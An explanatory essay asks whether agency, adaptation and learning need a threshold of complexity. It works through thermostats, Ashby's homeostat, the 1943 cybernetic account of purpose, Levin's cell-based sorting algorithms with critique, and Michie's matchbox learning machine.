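# Do Learning, Adaptation and Agency Begin at a Threshold of Complexity, or Are They Continuous with Simple Programs?

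## The question and the four answers to it

Agency, in the broadest sense, is the capacity to act towards goals. On almost every account people have it, and few would deny it to a dog digging for a buried bone. People disagree about whether bacteria, chess programs and household devices such as thermostats have it, and they disagree in much the same way about adaptation, learning and moral judgement. Does a system have to reach some level of complexity before it has any such capacity, or do short, ordinary programs already have it to a small degree? Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on the question, often using different definitions. In *A Matter of Time*, a theoretical study of biological agency, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) report that there is still no consensus on the point at which a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

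A 2022 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, illustrates the disagreement. The original poster complained that research on agency nearly always starts with humans, and proposed starting with the amoeba. The poster wrote that the difference between the two is one of quantity, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is close to believing that only humans have souls. A commenter replied that perhaps nothing should be called agency until "a certain threshold of complexity is passed", and that amoebas may fall short of it. Without such a threshold, the commenter asked, why not talk about the agency of electrons? The poster was willing to do so, and asked where the threshold, or zone, would be.

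Electrons are a problem for both of them. If agency shrinks as systems get simpler but never reaches zero, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes some systems from others. If it does reach zero, somebody has to say where, and on what scale. The commenter proposed that agency begins when something runs the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel, devised as an abstraction of fast decisions in combat. *The OODA Loop*, an essay on the same forum, describes a pilot who looks out of the canopy and checks the instruments (observe), combines what he finds with what he already knows into a mental model of the situation and his role in it (orient), chooses a response (decide), carries it out (act), and then starts the loop again.

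Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step, orienting. If orienting only means that a system's present state shapes its response to a signal, an amoeba creeping towards food does it, and arguably so does a thermostat. The requirement is much stricter if orienting means building a model of the situation that includes the system itself, and it is far from clear that an amoeba meets it. The commenter claimed only that the loop seemed necessary for meaningful agency, and thought it insufficient for an intelligent agent.

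### One capacity without the next

Adaptation is a change in a system that restores or improves its performance after its surroundings change. Learning is a lasting change in behaviour, caused by experience, that improves performance on some measure. A moral sense is the capacity to judge actions, including one's own, as right or wrong. A system can adapt without learning, learn without having agency, and have agency without a moral sense, although the four terms look like successive steps.

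A system can adapt without learning, as the pupil of an eye does when it widens in the dark. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) simulated another case in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They began with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past voltages, and added two slow variables. One rescales the incoming signal according to how far the variability of the device's internal state departs from a target, and the other shifts the baseline when the average of that state drifts. When they drove the plain memristor with a regular wave, its output kept tracing the same loop. The modified device's loop moved and changed shape as the device retuned itself. This is adaptation, but Kagan and colleagues say it involves no learning, a term they reserve for changes directed by a goal or a reward.

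Some researchers separate learning from adaptation much less sharply. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) critiques the branch of machine learning in which programs improve through reward. It counts among the field's dogmas the idea that learning means finding the solution to a task, and contrasts this with a view of learning as adaptation.

A spam filter learns, getting better with every message its user marks as junk, but most people would say that it sorts mail without pursuing anything. Whether they are right depends on how much agency requires. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a way of looking for agency in behaviour, as a field biologist might, by asking whether the system seems to be doing things or merely having things happen to it. A generous observer could count the spam filter as an agent by this test. Potter, in a thesis on agency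 from the standpoint of the natural sciences, requires more: an agent has to select and steer what it does, and has to do so for purposes, goals or reasons of its own. The spam filter doesn't meet this definition because its purpose belongs to its user. Conversely, an animal that hunted entirely by fixed instinct would have a fair claim to agency even if it had never learned anything.

A cat stalking a bird acts towards a goal, but hardly anyone thinks it judges the hunt right or wrong. Having a moral sense is also different from mattering morally, so two more terms are needed. A moral agent is a being whose actions others can morally assess, or whom they can hold responsible. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Kagan and colleagues similarly argue that two systems that process information in the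 same way deserve the same descriptive words, but that this does not imply they have the same moral standing.

### What "complexity" measures

A threshold of complexity requires a quantity to measure, and there are many candidates. Gell-Mann and Lloyd wrote that capturing all our notions of complexity would take a great many different concepts, and *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), a set of lecture slides, opens with Rolf Landauer's complaint that most proposed measures are "conspicuously vacuous". Four meanings of complexity matter to the dispute about agency.

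The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts, such as cells, transistors or gears, but it is a poor guide. Kagan and colleagues give the example of a Rube Goldberg machine, which uses a long chain of levers and rolling balls to do something trivial. Each stage passes its input along by a fixed rule, so the machine stays in the lowest of their classes of information processing no matter how many stages are added.

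Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, has an exact definition, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here x is a string of ones and zeros, U is a universal machine (one that can carry out any computation when given the right program), p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K because a one-line instruction prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million because no program does much better than listing them. Most strings are incompressible, and fewer than one in a thousand compresses by even ten bits.

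Pure noise therefore gets the top score, and a recording of radio static would pass a threshold based on program length alone before an amoeba did. Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed using "effective complexity" instead, which is the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out its random features. Noise then no longer scores highest, but somebody has to decide which features count as regularities.

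A third meaning is how much a system holds in memory and how many operations it performs. The fourth is the kind of organisation, or how the parts depend on one another. In *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*, Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012) attribute the radical difference between computers and brains to how convoluted a system's internal causes are and how its dynamics stack into levels, rather than to the number of elements, interactions or operations. They propose a measure of this kind of complexity that is largely independent of the usual ones.

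A small example shows how the four differ. A program of a few dozen lines learns a board game by playing against itself. It keeps a table with a score for every position it has met, and after each game it raises the scores of positions on the winning side and lowers the rest. The table starts empty, but after ten million games it may have millions of entries, and the program plays far better. The stored state has grown, but the computer has gained no parts and the program no lines. The organisation hasn't changed either, since people still build, power and repair the machine as before.

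The program length of the finished table has hardly risen either. Anyone who has the program, the seed of its random-number generator and the number of games can regenerate the table exactly, so K(table) cannot exceed the combined length of those three by more than a constant. Finzi and colleagues find the same puzzle in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned board games without studying human games. Its rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained networks are large and play at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues reject the conclusion, implied by the standard measures of information, that AlphaZero has learned next to nothing. They argue that program length does not count the work of running the program. An observer with limited computing time cannot rerun ten million games, so for that observer the finished table contains a great deal of information.

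The game-player is complex when measured by stored state but not when measured by program length. A claim that agency begins at a certain complexity is therefore too indefinite to test unless it is tied to one of these scales.

### Four positions

On the threshold view, a capacity is absent below some level of complexity and present above it. The LessWrong commenter suggested this, and Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, mention researchers who confine cognition to animals with a nervous system or with sufficiently complex internal models of the world. Kagan and colleagues defend a related view, in which the threshold depends on the kind of processing rather than the amount. Their Class I systems turn input straight into output, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems revise their own rules based on what they have done.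 Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough to make a system one. A system can be simple and still belong to Class III, as their own adaptive memristor does with only a handful of equations. The boundaries between classes are also not always clear. They put the "on/off" thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers use the two names for much the same device.

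On the continuity view, simple programs have the capacity in a small degree and complex systems have more of it. The view's most thorough defender is the biologist Michael Levin. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) denies that there is any "bright line separating true cognition from 'just physics'" and arranges systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock has to be rewired, a simple circuit that holds some quantity steady needs only a new set point, animals respond to reward and punishment, and a human being may respond to an argument. Researchers place a system on this scale by experiment, looking for the method that gives the most control for the least knowledge and effort. The scheme's great merit is that it can be tested. But rewiring and argument look like different kinds of tool, and Levin himself speaks of "major transitions", so his continuum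 has more steps in it than his denial of a bright line suggests.

Defenders of the organisational view think agency depends on a particular kind of organisation, usually one in which a system produces and maintains itself, so they think both camps are wrong to focus on the amount of complexity. Jaeger and colleagues define natural agency as a living system's capability to initiate actions according to its own internal norms. They see a "discrete discontinuity" between the living and the non-living, with even the simplest bacterium on one side and every existing computer on the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who share much of this outlook, also say that the important contrast is not between simple and complex systems. *Cognition spaces* (2026) plots agency and computational complexity on separate axes. Organisms spread out along the agency axis, while artificial systems cluster at high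 computation and low agency. This gap is partly a product of the definition, because *Cognition spaces* treats biological agency as inseparable from self-maintenance, and today's programs do not maintain themselves. Some biologists reject the whole approach. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2024) examines the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has an agency that physiological mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain, and judges it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

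On the observer-relative view, whether a system is an agent depends on the description or frame someone chooses for it, so there is no frame-independent fact for the other three views to argue about. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) say that a frame has to specify where the system's boundary runs, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Nothing in a rock rules out describing it as having the goal of rolling downhill, so excluding that description takes a principle from outside the rock. Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That is a drawback but hardly a refutation, since velocity also depends on a frame and physicists can still measure it. But physicists have exact rules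 for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have nothing comparable yet. They acknowledge that they offer no formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

These positions overlap. Levin is a gradualist, but he also calls estimates of intelligence observer-dependent. Jaeger and colleagues believe in a sharp boundary as firmly as any threshold theorist, but they don't think a system can cross it by adding more of the same.

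### Gradual series and sudden changes

Two common arguments in this debate fail. The first is that humans differ from single cells only in degree, because evolution led from one to the other by small steps, none of which turned a non-agent into an agent. By the same reasoning, bald men would differ from hairy men only in degree, because no single hair makes a man bald, and yet some men are bald and others are not. The small steps do show that the boundary may be blurred, which counts against a threshold at an exact point but not against a threshold zone. The second argument is that a threshold must lie between amoebas and humans because they plainly differ, but the difference alone does not prove this.

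Agency may not vary along a single scale, as baldness does. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a system can meet some of the conditions they examine, such as self-maintenance and anticipation, without meeting others. One system may keep a memory of its past without maintaining itself, while another maintains itself without sensing and responding to its surroundings. The question of which is closer to agency may have no answer. On their account, agency can arise gradually and still be a real distinction, even if systems can't all be ranked in a single order.

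The other bad argument is that if the parts change smoothly, the whole must too. Water is the standard counterexample. It stays liquid as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, but a degree or so lower, given time, it freezes, although its molecules and the forces between them are the same. A threshold theorist therefore does not need to find a new ingredient in brains or large programs, and a believer in continuity cannot infer from shared ingredients that small systems have a little of whatever large ones have.

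Even here, though, the suddenness depends on the scale. A graph of the amount of ice against temperature shows a jump, but a graph against heat lost shows a gradual rise, because each gram of water at 0°C has to give up about 334 joules to freeze completely and is half ice when it has given up half of that. Anyone who reports a jump in learning or agency has to say which steadily increasing quantity they measured it against, because the same change may be gradual when measured against another.

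## Goal-seeking by fixed rules: thermostats, the homeostat and sorting programs

A household thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by repeatedly measuring the air temperature, comparing it with the setting, and switching the heater on or off as needed. With the dial at 20°C, for example, it might switch the heater on when the room cools below 19.5°C and off when it warms above 20.5°C. The gap between these two limits stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. It also gives the thermostat one bit of memory, because at 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last.

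A heater on a timer, running for thirty minutes in every hour, might keep the same room just as comfortable as a thermostat would on an average day. If somebody opens a window, the timer still runs the heater for thirty minutes an hour and the room gets cold, but the thermostat runs it for longer. The thermostat has no sensor for windows or weather and doesn't need one, because anything that cools the room lowers the temperature it measures. The thermostat uses feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next action.

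The thermostat's rule never changes, so after ten winters the device still switches at the same two temperatures. The rule works only if closing the switch warms the room, and the device cannot check this. If an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, a cold room closes the switch, the air conditioner makes the room colder, and the switch stays closed. The device still measures, compares and acts, but its action now increases the error.

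### Purpose as feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that goal-directed behaviour is behaviour controlled by feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes organisms and machines as posing the same problem, that of signals travelling in closed paths. The theory dealt with the information going round the circuit, regardless of the energy involved, so it could cover both nerves and wires.

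Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. They called behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

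Most machines fail this test, though a torpedo that homes in on its target passes. A roulette wheel fails because its makers designed it to have no aim. A clock fails because its hands don't move towards any final state, even though people make clocks for a purpose. The purpose people have in building a machine is therefore different from any purpose in the machine's own behaviour.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they used feedback to make the idea more precise. They meant negative feedback, in which behaviour depends on the remaining distance from the goal, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog doesn't use this kind of feedback, because the strike is over before signals from its eyes could reach its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour "teleological", from the Greek for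 end or goal, only if signals from the goal correct it along the way.

They then divided feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, without predicting, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes prediction of a still higher order.

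This ordering doesn't follow complexity in any simple way. It classes a bloodhound on a trail as non-predictive, because scent gives the dog information about distance but not time, while some machines of the 1940s already made predictions. Rosenblueth and colleagues found no difference in kind between the behaviour of organisms and that of machines, although they thought the inner workings very different. Yet they also suggested that the discontinuity between humans and other mammals might come from the human ability to make predictions of a much higher order. Their scheme, which included both torpedoes and cats, therefore allowed for something like a threshold near the top, produced by a greater degree of an ability that other animals and some machines also had.

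Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that comparing people with machines could explain something was a fault that both can show. A machine that steers by the light from a moving target can overshoot badly. The error signal then turns it back too hard, it overshoots on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do much the same when they try to drink. They seem normal at rest, but as the glass approaches the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

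The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that their account of purpose was far too broad, because almost anything a machine does ends in a definite relation to something else. If a clock's spring breaks on the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, the clock has reached a definite relation in time to another event, and an imaginative observer may interpret that as its goal. Taylor and later critics also argued that the account leaves out obvious cases of purpose. A man groping in the dark for matches that aren't in the room is acting with a purpose, but no signals from the matches can be guiding his hand.

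Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (October 1950). They defended the vocabulary as a matter of scientific method. They held that the only fruitful way to study people and animals is with methods that would also work on machines, and that they had chosen their terms to stress this.

That is a reason for using one vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether the vocabulary identifies purpose. The feedback requirement rules out the clock, since no error signal guided the spring towards midnight. The missing matches are a harder case. One solution is to locate the goal inside the system, in the value against which it compares its measurements. A thermostat in a house too draughty ever to reach 20°C is still set to 20°C and keeps the heater running, much as the man keeps groping for the matches. But we may then have to look inside a failing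 system to know its goal, which gives up part of the 1943 programme. That programme deliberately ignored internal structure and considered only inputs and outputs.

### A loop that changes the settings

The thermostat wired to an air conditioner is stuck because nothing in it can alter its rule. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of fault. It had four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current that depended on its magnet's angle and acted on all four units, including itself, so a nudge to one magnet disturbed them all. The machine's settings determined how strong each influence was and whether it pushed a magnet towards the centre or away from it.

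With good settings, the magnets swung back to the centre after a nudge and stayed there. This ordinary feedback was the machine's first loop. A second, slower loop changed the settings. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch in that unit moved to its next position and replaced some of the unit's settings with values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The machine then ran briefly with the new values. If the magnet was still outside its limits, the switch moved again, and this repeated until the magnet came back within them. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

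Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing one of its connections by hand, which repeated the electrician's mistake. An influence that had been bringing a magnet back now drove it away. The magnets swung out of range, the switches began to step, and after some trial and error the machine reached settings that were stable with the reversed connection.

A toy version with a single variable shows the principle. Let x be the distance from the centre, with limits at −10 and 10, and let it change at each step according to

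x(next) = x + s·e·x.

The machine controls s, a setting between −1 and 1, while its surroundings control e, which is either 1 or −1. When e is 1, any negative s shrinks the error x, and s = −0.5 halves it at every step. If e changes to −1, the same setting makes the error grow by half at each step, so an x of 1 becomes 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and then 11.4. Because 11.4 is outside the limits, the machine draws a new s at random. Half the possible values are positive and will bring x back, so it takes two draws on average to find one.

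This is adaptation, because the surroundings changed and a change in the machine restored its performance. On a generous reading it is also learning, since the new setting lasts, came about through experience and works better than the old one. But the old setting is worse only because the flip had just made it useless. The machine performs no better than it did before the flip, and it is no better prepared for the next one. When e goes back to 1, the machine needs a negative setting again, but it has kept no record of the one that used to work, so it has to search again. The search takes two random draws on average, whether the flip is the first or the hundredth. A slightly different machine could acquire a skill. If it stored its last two successful settings and, after each flip, first tried the one not in use, it would soon stop needing random draws.

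Keeping partial successes matters even more in a large machine. Suppose twenty switches each have an even chance of landing on a good position. If all twenty must be right at once and every failure resets them all, the search takes about a million tries on average (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If the machine can work on one switch at a time and keep each one in place once it is right, it needs about forty. Ashby argued that a large system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can settle more or less separately.

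Turning a thermostat into a homeostat takes little extra code. In the toy version, the second loop is a single instruction that draws a new s whenever x leaves its limits. A thousand thermostats side by side would have far more parts but could not adapt this way. The homeostat can because one of its loops changes the settings of another, and a machine either has such a loop or doesn't. So adaptation does begin abruptly in this series, but it begins with a particular arrangement of parts that fits into a very short program.

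### Sorting a list without a controller

Ashby designed the homeostat to recover from disturbances. Michael Levin, who defends the continuity view, wanted to know whether a similar ability might appear in programs that nobody had designed for it. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied standard programs that put a list of numbers in order. They chose sorting because arranging organs along a body is a little like arranging numbers along a line. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, for example, the features move to roughly the right places as it turns into a frog. An unknown mechanism might always be responsible for what a living cell does, but a sorting program is only a few lines long, so it has no room for a hidden mechanism. They took their definition of "goal" from the 1943 paper, counting any end state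 that a system can to some extent reach despite obstacles.

They used three standard methods. In bubble sort, a controller goes through the list repeatedly and swaps any two neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, it takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. In selection sort, it repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position.

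Zhang and colleagues then removed the controller. They called each number a cell and gave it its own copy of a rule, and all the copies ran in parallel. A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger. An insertion cell can read all the numbers to its left, but it waits until they are in order and can swap only with the nearest. A selection cell has a target place, at first the far left of the list. If the number there is larger than its own, the cell swaps with it, however far away it is, and if the number is smaller, the cell moves its target one place to the right.

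Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times on shuffled lists of 100 cells, and all three versions sorted the lists. The bubble and insertion cells needed about as many swaps as the ordinary programs. When comparisons were counted as well, the ordinary programs took about 1.5 times as many steps as the cells for bubble sort and twice as many for insertion sort. The selection cells did worse than the ordinary program on both measures and needed 11 times as many swaps.

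The swap counts match because bubble and insertion sort only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each swap corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the number of swaps equals the number of pairs out of order at the start, whether a controller or the cells make the swaps. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, including distant ones, and in a shuffled list about half of them, 2,475, are out of order. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,448.8 swaps for bubble cells, 2,482.8 for insertion cells and 2,476.02 for a mixture of the two.

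### Frozen cells

In the next experiments some of the cells were defective, or "frozen". One kind of frozen cell never started a swap, but healthy cells could still move it. The other kind couldn't move at all. Zhang and colleagues counted the neighbouring pairs that were out of order in the final lists, and the cell versions left fewer than the ordinary programs did with both kinds of frozen cell.

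With movable frozen cells, bubble cells did best. They left an average of 0 errors with one frozen cell, 0.8 with two and 2.64 with three, while selection cells left 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24. Bubble cells probably did best because either member of a badly ordered pair can start the swap, so the pair can still be corrected when one of them is frozen.

With immovable cells the ranking reversed. Bubble cells left an average of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors with one, two and three immovable cells, while selection cells left 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91. The published rules explain these figures fairly well. A bubble cell can swap only with its neighbour, so it can't get past a frozen cell, and the numbers on each side sort themselves separately. Each frozen cell can therefore leave at most two neighbouring pairs out of order, one on each side of it, and the averages are a little under two errors per frozen cell.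 Selection cells can move past a frozen cell, and they end up with everything in order except the frozen number itself, which typically causes one error.

If the wall stands in the middle of the list, some numbers that belong on the right remain trapped on the left and vice versa, and roughly a quarter of all 4,950 pairs are still out of order at the end. Yet only two of the 99 neighbouring pairs are out of order, so counting just those pairs makes the list look almost perfectly sorted.

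Zhang and colleagues call the cells' rules open-loop, meaning without feedback, because no cell checks whether its last move had the desired effect. This is correct for the list as a whole, since no cell measures the overall order. But each cell compares itself with other cells before it moves, and the result depends on earlier moves. If a swap fails, the two numbers are still out of order at the next comparison, and the cell attempts the swap again. Locally, a bubble cell therefore measures, compares and acts much as a thermostat does. A program without this feedback, which worked through a list of swaps prepared in advance, would make an error at the first frozen cell and further errors after it.

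### Delayed gratification

The study's boldest claim concerns what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily in order to reach it. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James illustrated this ability by comparing a magnet with Romeo. A magnet drawn to another magnet keeps pressing against a barrier between them, while Romeo will go round a wall between himself and Juliet even if that takes him further from her for a while. To look for this ability in the sorting runs, Zhang and colleagues tracked how well ordered the list was, found the places where order fell and then rose again, and divided the rise by the fall.

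All the programs backtracked at times. A random process would too, so Zhang and colleagues asked whether backtracking increased when frozen cells acted as obstacles. Their index for bubble cells rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion cells it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. The ordinary bubble and insertion programs also showed a rising trend, but neither version of selection sort showed a clear one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that backtracking in bubble and insertion sort is sensitive to context.

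Much depends on how order is measured, as the list 3 4 1 2 shows (this example is not from the paper). Only the middle pair is the wrong way round, so bubble sort's only possible move is to swap the 4 and the 1.

| List | Neighbouring pairs out of order | All pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first swap increases the number of neighbouring pairs that are out of order, and a later swap makes up for it. But if we count all out-of-order pairs, neighbouring or not, every swap lowers the total, however long the list. This is because each swap in bubble or insertion sort corrects exactly one pair, with or without frozen cells. By this measure, the two programs never backtrack.

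A defender of the study could fairly reply that Romeo's detour is also a setback on only one measure. It takes him further from Juliet in a straight line, but every step shortens the distance he still has to walk. Perhaps neighbouring pairs correspond to the straight-line distance, and all pairs to the walking distance. But Romeo takes the detour because of the wall, and would otherwise walk straight to her. Bubble sort takes its backward step in 3 4 1 2 with no obstacle in its way and no other move open to it.

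That leaves the rise in the index from 0.24 to 0.37 as frozen cells are added. The index was already at about two thirds of its final value with no frozen cells, and a healthy cell follows the same rule whether or not its neighbour is defective. Frozen cells change which swaps happen and in what order, which alone could raise the index. It would help to run the same shuffled list once with a frozen cell and once without, and check whether the extra backward steps lead to a better final order than the list would otherwise have reached.

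Selection cells provide a more convincing example of a detour. In one of the paper's illustrations, a cell with the value 3 can't move into the third place because a frozen cell occupies it, so it goes to the fourth. Order falls briefly, then recovers once the 5 and the 6 have swapped. The obstacle causes the change of route here, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between obstacles and backtracking for this method.

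### Clustering by rule

With no controller, Zhang and colleagues could give different rules to different cells in the same list, much as biologists sometimes combine cells from two species in one embryo. The mixed lists still sorted completely when all the cells had the same goal. When one kind of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards, the list settled into a compromise, with final order between about 38 and 74 per cent depending on which two kinds were paired.

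They also measured how often a cell's neighbour followed the same rule as the cell itself. In a list with two rules, this fraction began at 0.5 because they had assigned the rules at random, and it ended at 0.5 because a number's final place does not depend on its rule. It rose during sorting, although no cell can detect which rule any cell follows. As a control, they ran lists in which the two "kinds" of cell had different labels but identical rules.

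| Mixture | Peak clustering | Peak in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The control peaks are probably above 0.5 because each is the highest value that clustering reaches during a run. In a list of 100 cells, chance alone moves clustering up or down by about 0.05 at any moment, so the maximum is usually well above the average. The control peaks are therefore a fairer standard than 0.5, and the effect is much smaller when measured against them. For bubble and insertion cells, the effect is about as large as the typical variation between control runs, although it is still statistically significant over 100 runs.

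Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute the clustering to a difference in speed. A selection cell can cross the whole list in one swap, while a bubble cell moves one place at a time. If the fast cells reach their destinations first, they will be next to each other until the slow ones arrive and separate them. To test this, the researchers used lists in which each value from 1 to 10 occurred ten times. Cells with the same value can stand in any order, so nothing forces a cluster of fast cells to break up. In the two mixtures that combined fast and slow cells, clustering rose and stayed high to the end. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which move at similar speeds, it peaked 13 per cent of the way through and didn't last. The researchers concluded that speed can explain the clustering.

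They also wrote that the clustering appears to "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. Under the stricter test in the 1943 paper, a thermostat's setting counts as a goal because the device corrects departures from it. Settling at a value is not enough, since nearly every process that stops changing stops at some value. Nobody disturbed the clustering to see whether it would return to 0.69. An experimenter could easily do this in the lists with repeated values, by swapping fast and slow cells that have the same number and then letting the program continue.

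In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin suggested that cells might in effect prefer neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes living things and other self-organising systems as minimising a quantity related to surprise, thought the sorting cells could be described this way. But he treated this as an optional interpretation and said his theory itself only describes systems that organise themselves. This is close to the observer-relative view, on which a goal belongs to the chosen description.

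Goldstein made a different suggestion, that the description of the list as a whole tends to get shorter. When rules cluster, one can write "the first five cells follow the same rule" instead of listing them one by one. This description length is program length again, and it does fall, but mainly because the list is getting sorted. Specifying one particular order of 100 different numbers takes about 525 bits, and specifying the sorted order takes almost none, so any working sort saves nearly all of them. Clustering, even at its highest peak of 0.72, saves only about 14 of the roughly 100 bits needed to list the rules, and that saving disappears by the end if the numbers are all different.

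### Are they still the same algorithms?

In a 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim responded to the study after listening to a critique by Brett Hall on his podcast TokCast. Vladiim argued that once every number acts on its own, the experimenter is studying a system of many interacting agents rather than bubble sort. Researchers have long known that such systems produce unexpected patterns. The standard example is John Conway's Game of Life of 1970, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

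The objection is strongest against the clustering result. An ordinary sorting program has one controller and one rule, so it has no mixture that could cluster. The objection is weaker against the backtracking result, because the ordinary versions of bubble and insertion sort also backtracked, and did so more when cells were frozen. Bubble and insertion cells follow different rules but hardly separated, which counts against the post's claim that agents with different strategies will of course separate into groups.

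Running bubble sort locally and in parallel was not a new idea either. The interface designer Bret Victor drew attention to a 1977 *Scientific American* article on microelectronics and computer science. In an email, *Ivan Sutherland and Carver Mead choose bubble sort*, Victor (2015) wrote that bubble sort beats quicksort, normally a much faster method, once one accounts for parallel operation and communication overhead. Bubble sort is slow only on a machine that does one thing at a time, so engineers have been willing to call the parallel version by the same name.

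The name makes little difference to the continuity view, which depends on there being short programs that pursue a target despite obstacles. The altered programs are still only a few lines long. The objection is a bigger problem for Levin's more striking claim, that algorithms students have written for decades had abilities nobody had noticed.

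## Learning by short programs and by single cells

Ashby's homeostat could adapt, but it kept no record of the settings that had worked. To learn, a system needs some state that lasts from one trial to the next, such as a number, a handful of beads or the concentration of a molecule. It also needs a rule that changes this state according to what happened. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, showed in 1961 that even a machine made of matchboxes could learn. He built it because he had trouble getting time on a computer.

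### The matchbox machine

Michie's machine, MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moved first. As Michie (1963) explained in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, each box stood for one position the machine might face, and the colours of the beads inside stood for the squares it could play. The operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forwards until one bead rolled into a V-shaped corner. The colour of that bead was the machine's move, and the box stayed open until the game ended. After a win, the operator added three beads to each open box, matching the colour drawn from that box, and after a draw he added one. After a loss, he removed the drawn bead from each open box.

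Suppose a box holds four beads for each of two moves, so that each move has a 50 per cent chance of being played. If the machine plays the first move and wins, that move then has seven of the eleven beads, and its chance rises to 64 per cent. After a draw it has five of nine, or 56 per cent, and after a loss it has three of seven, or 43 per cent.

Michie put four beads of each colour in the box for the opening move, three in the boxes for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth. The same reward therefore has more effect late in the game. In a last-move box with one bead for each of two moves, a win raises the chance of choosing the same move again from 50 to 80 per cent, and a loss removes that move for good. Michie wanted this because later moves are more likely to have decided the result.

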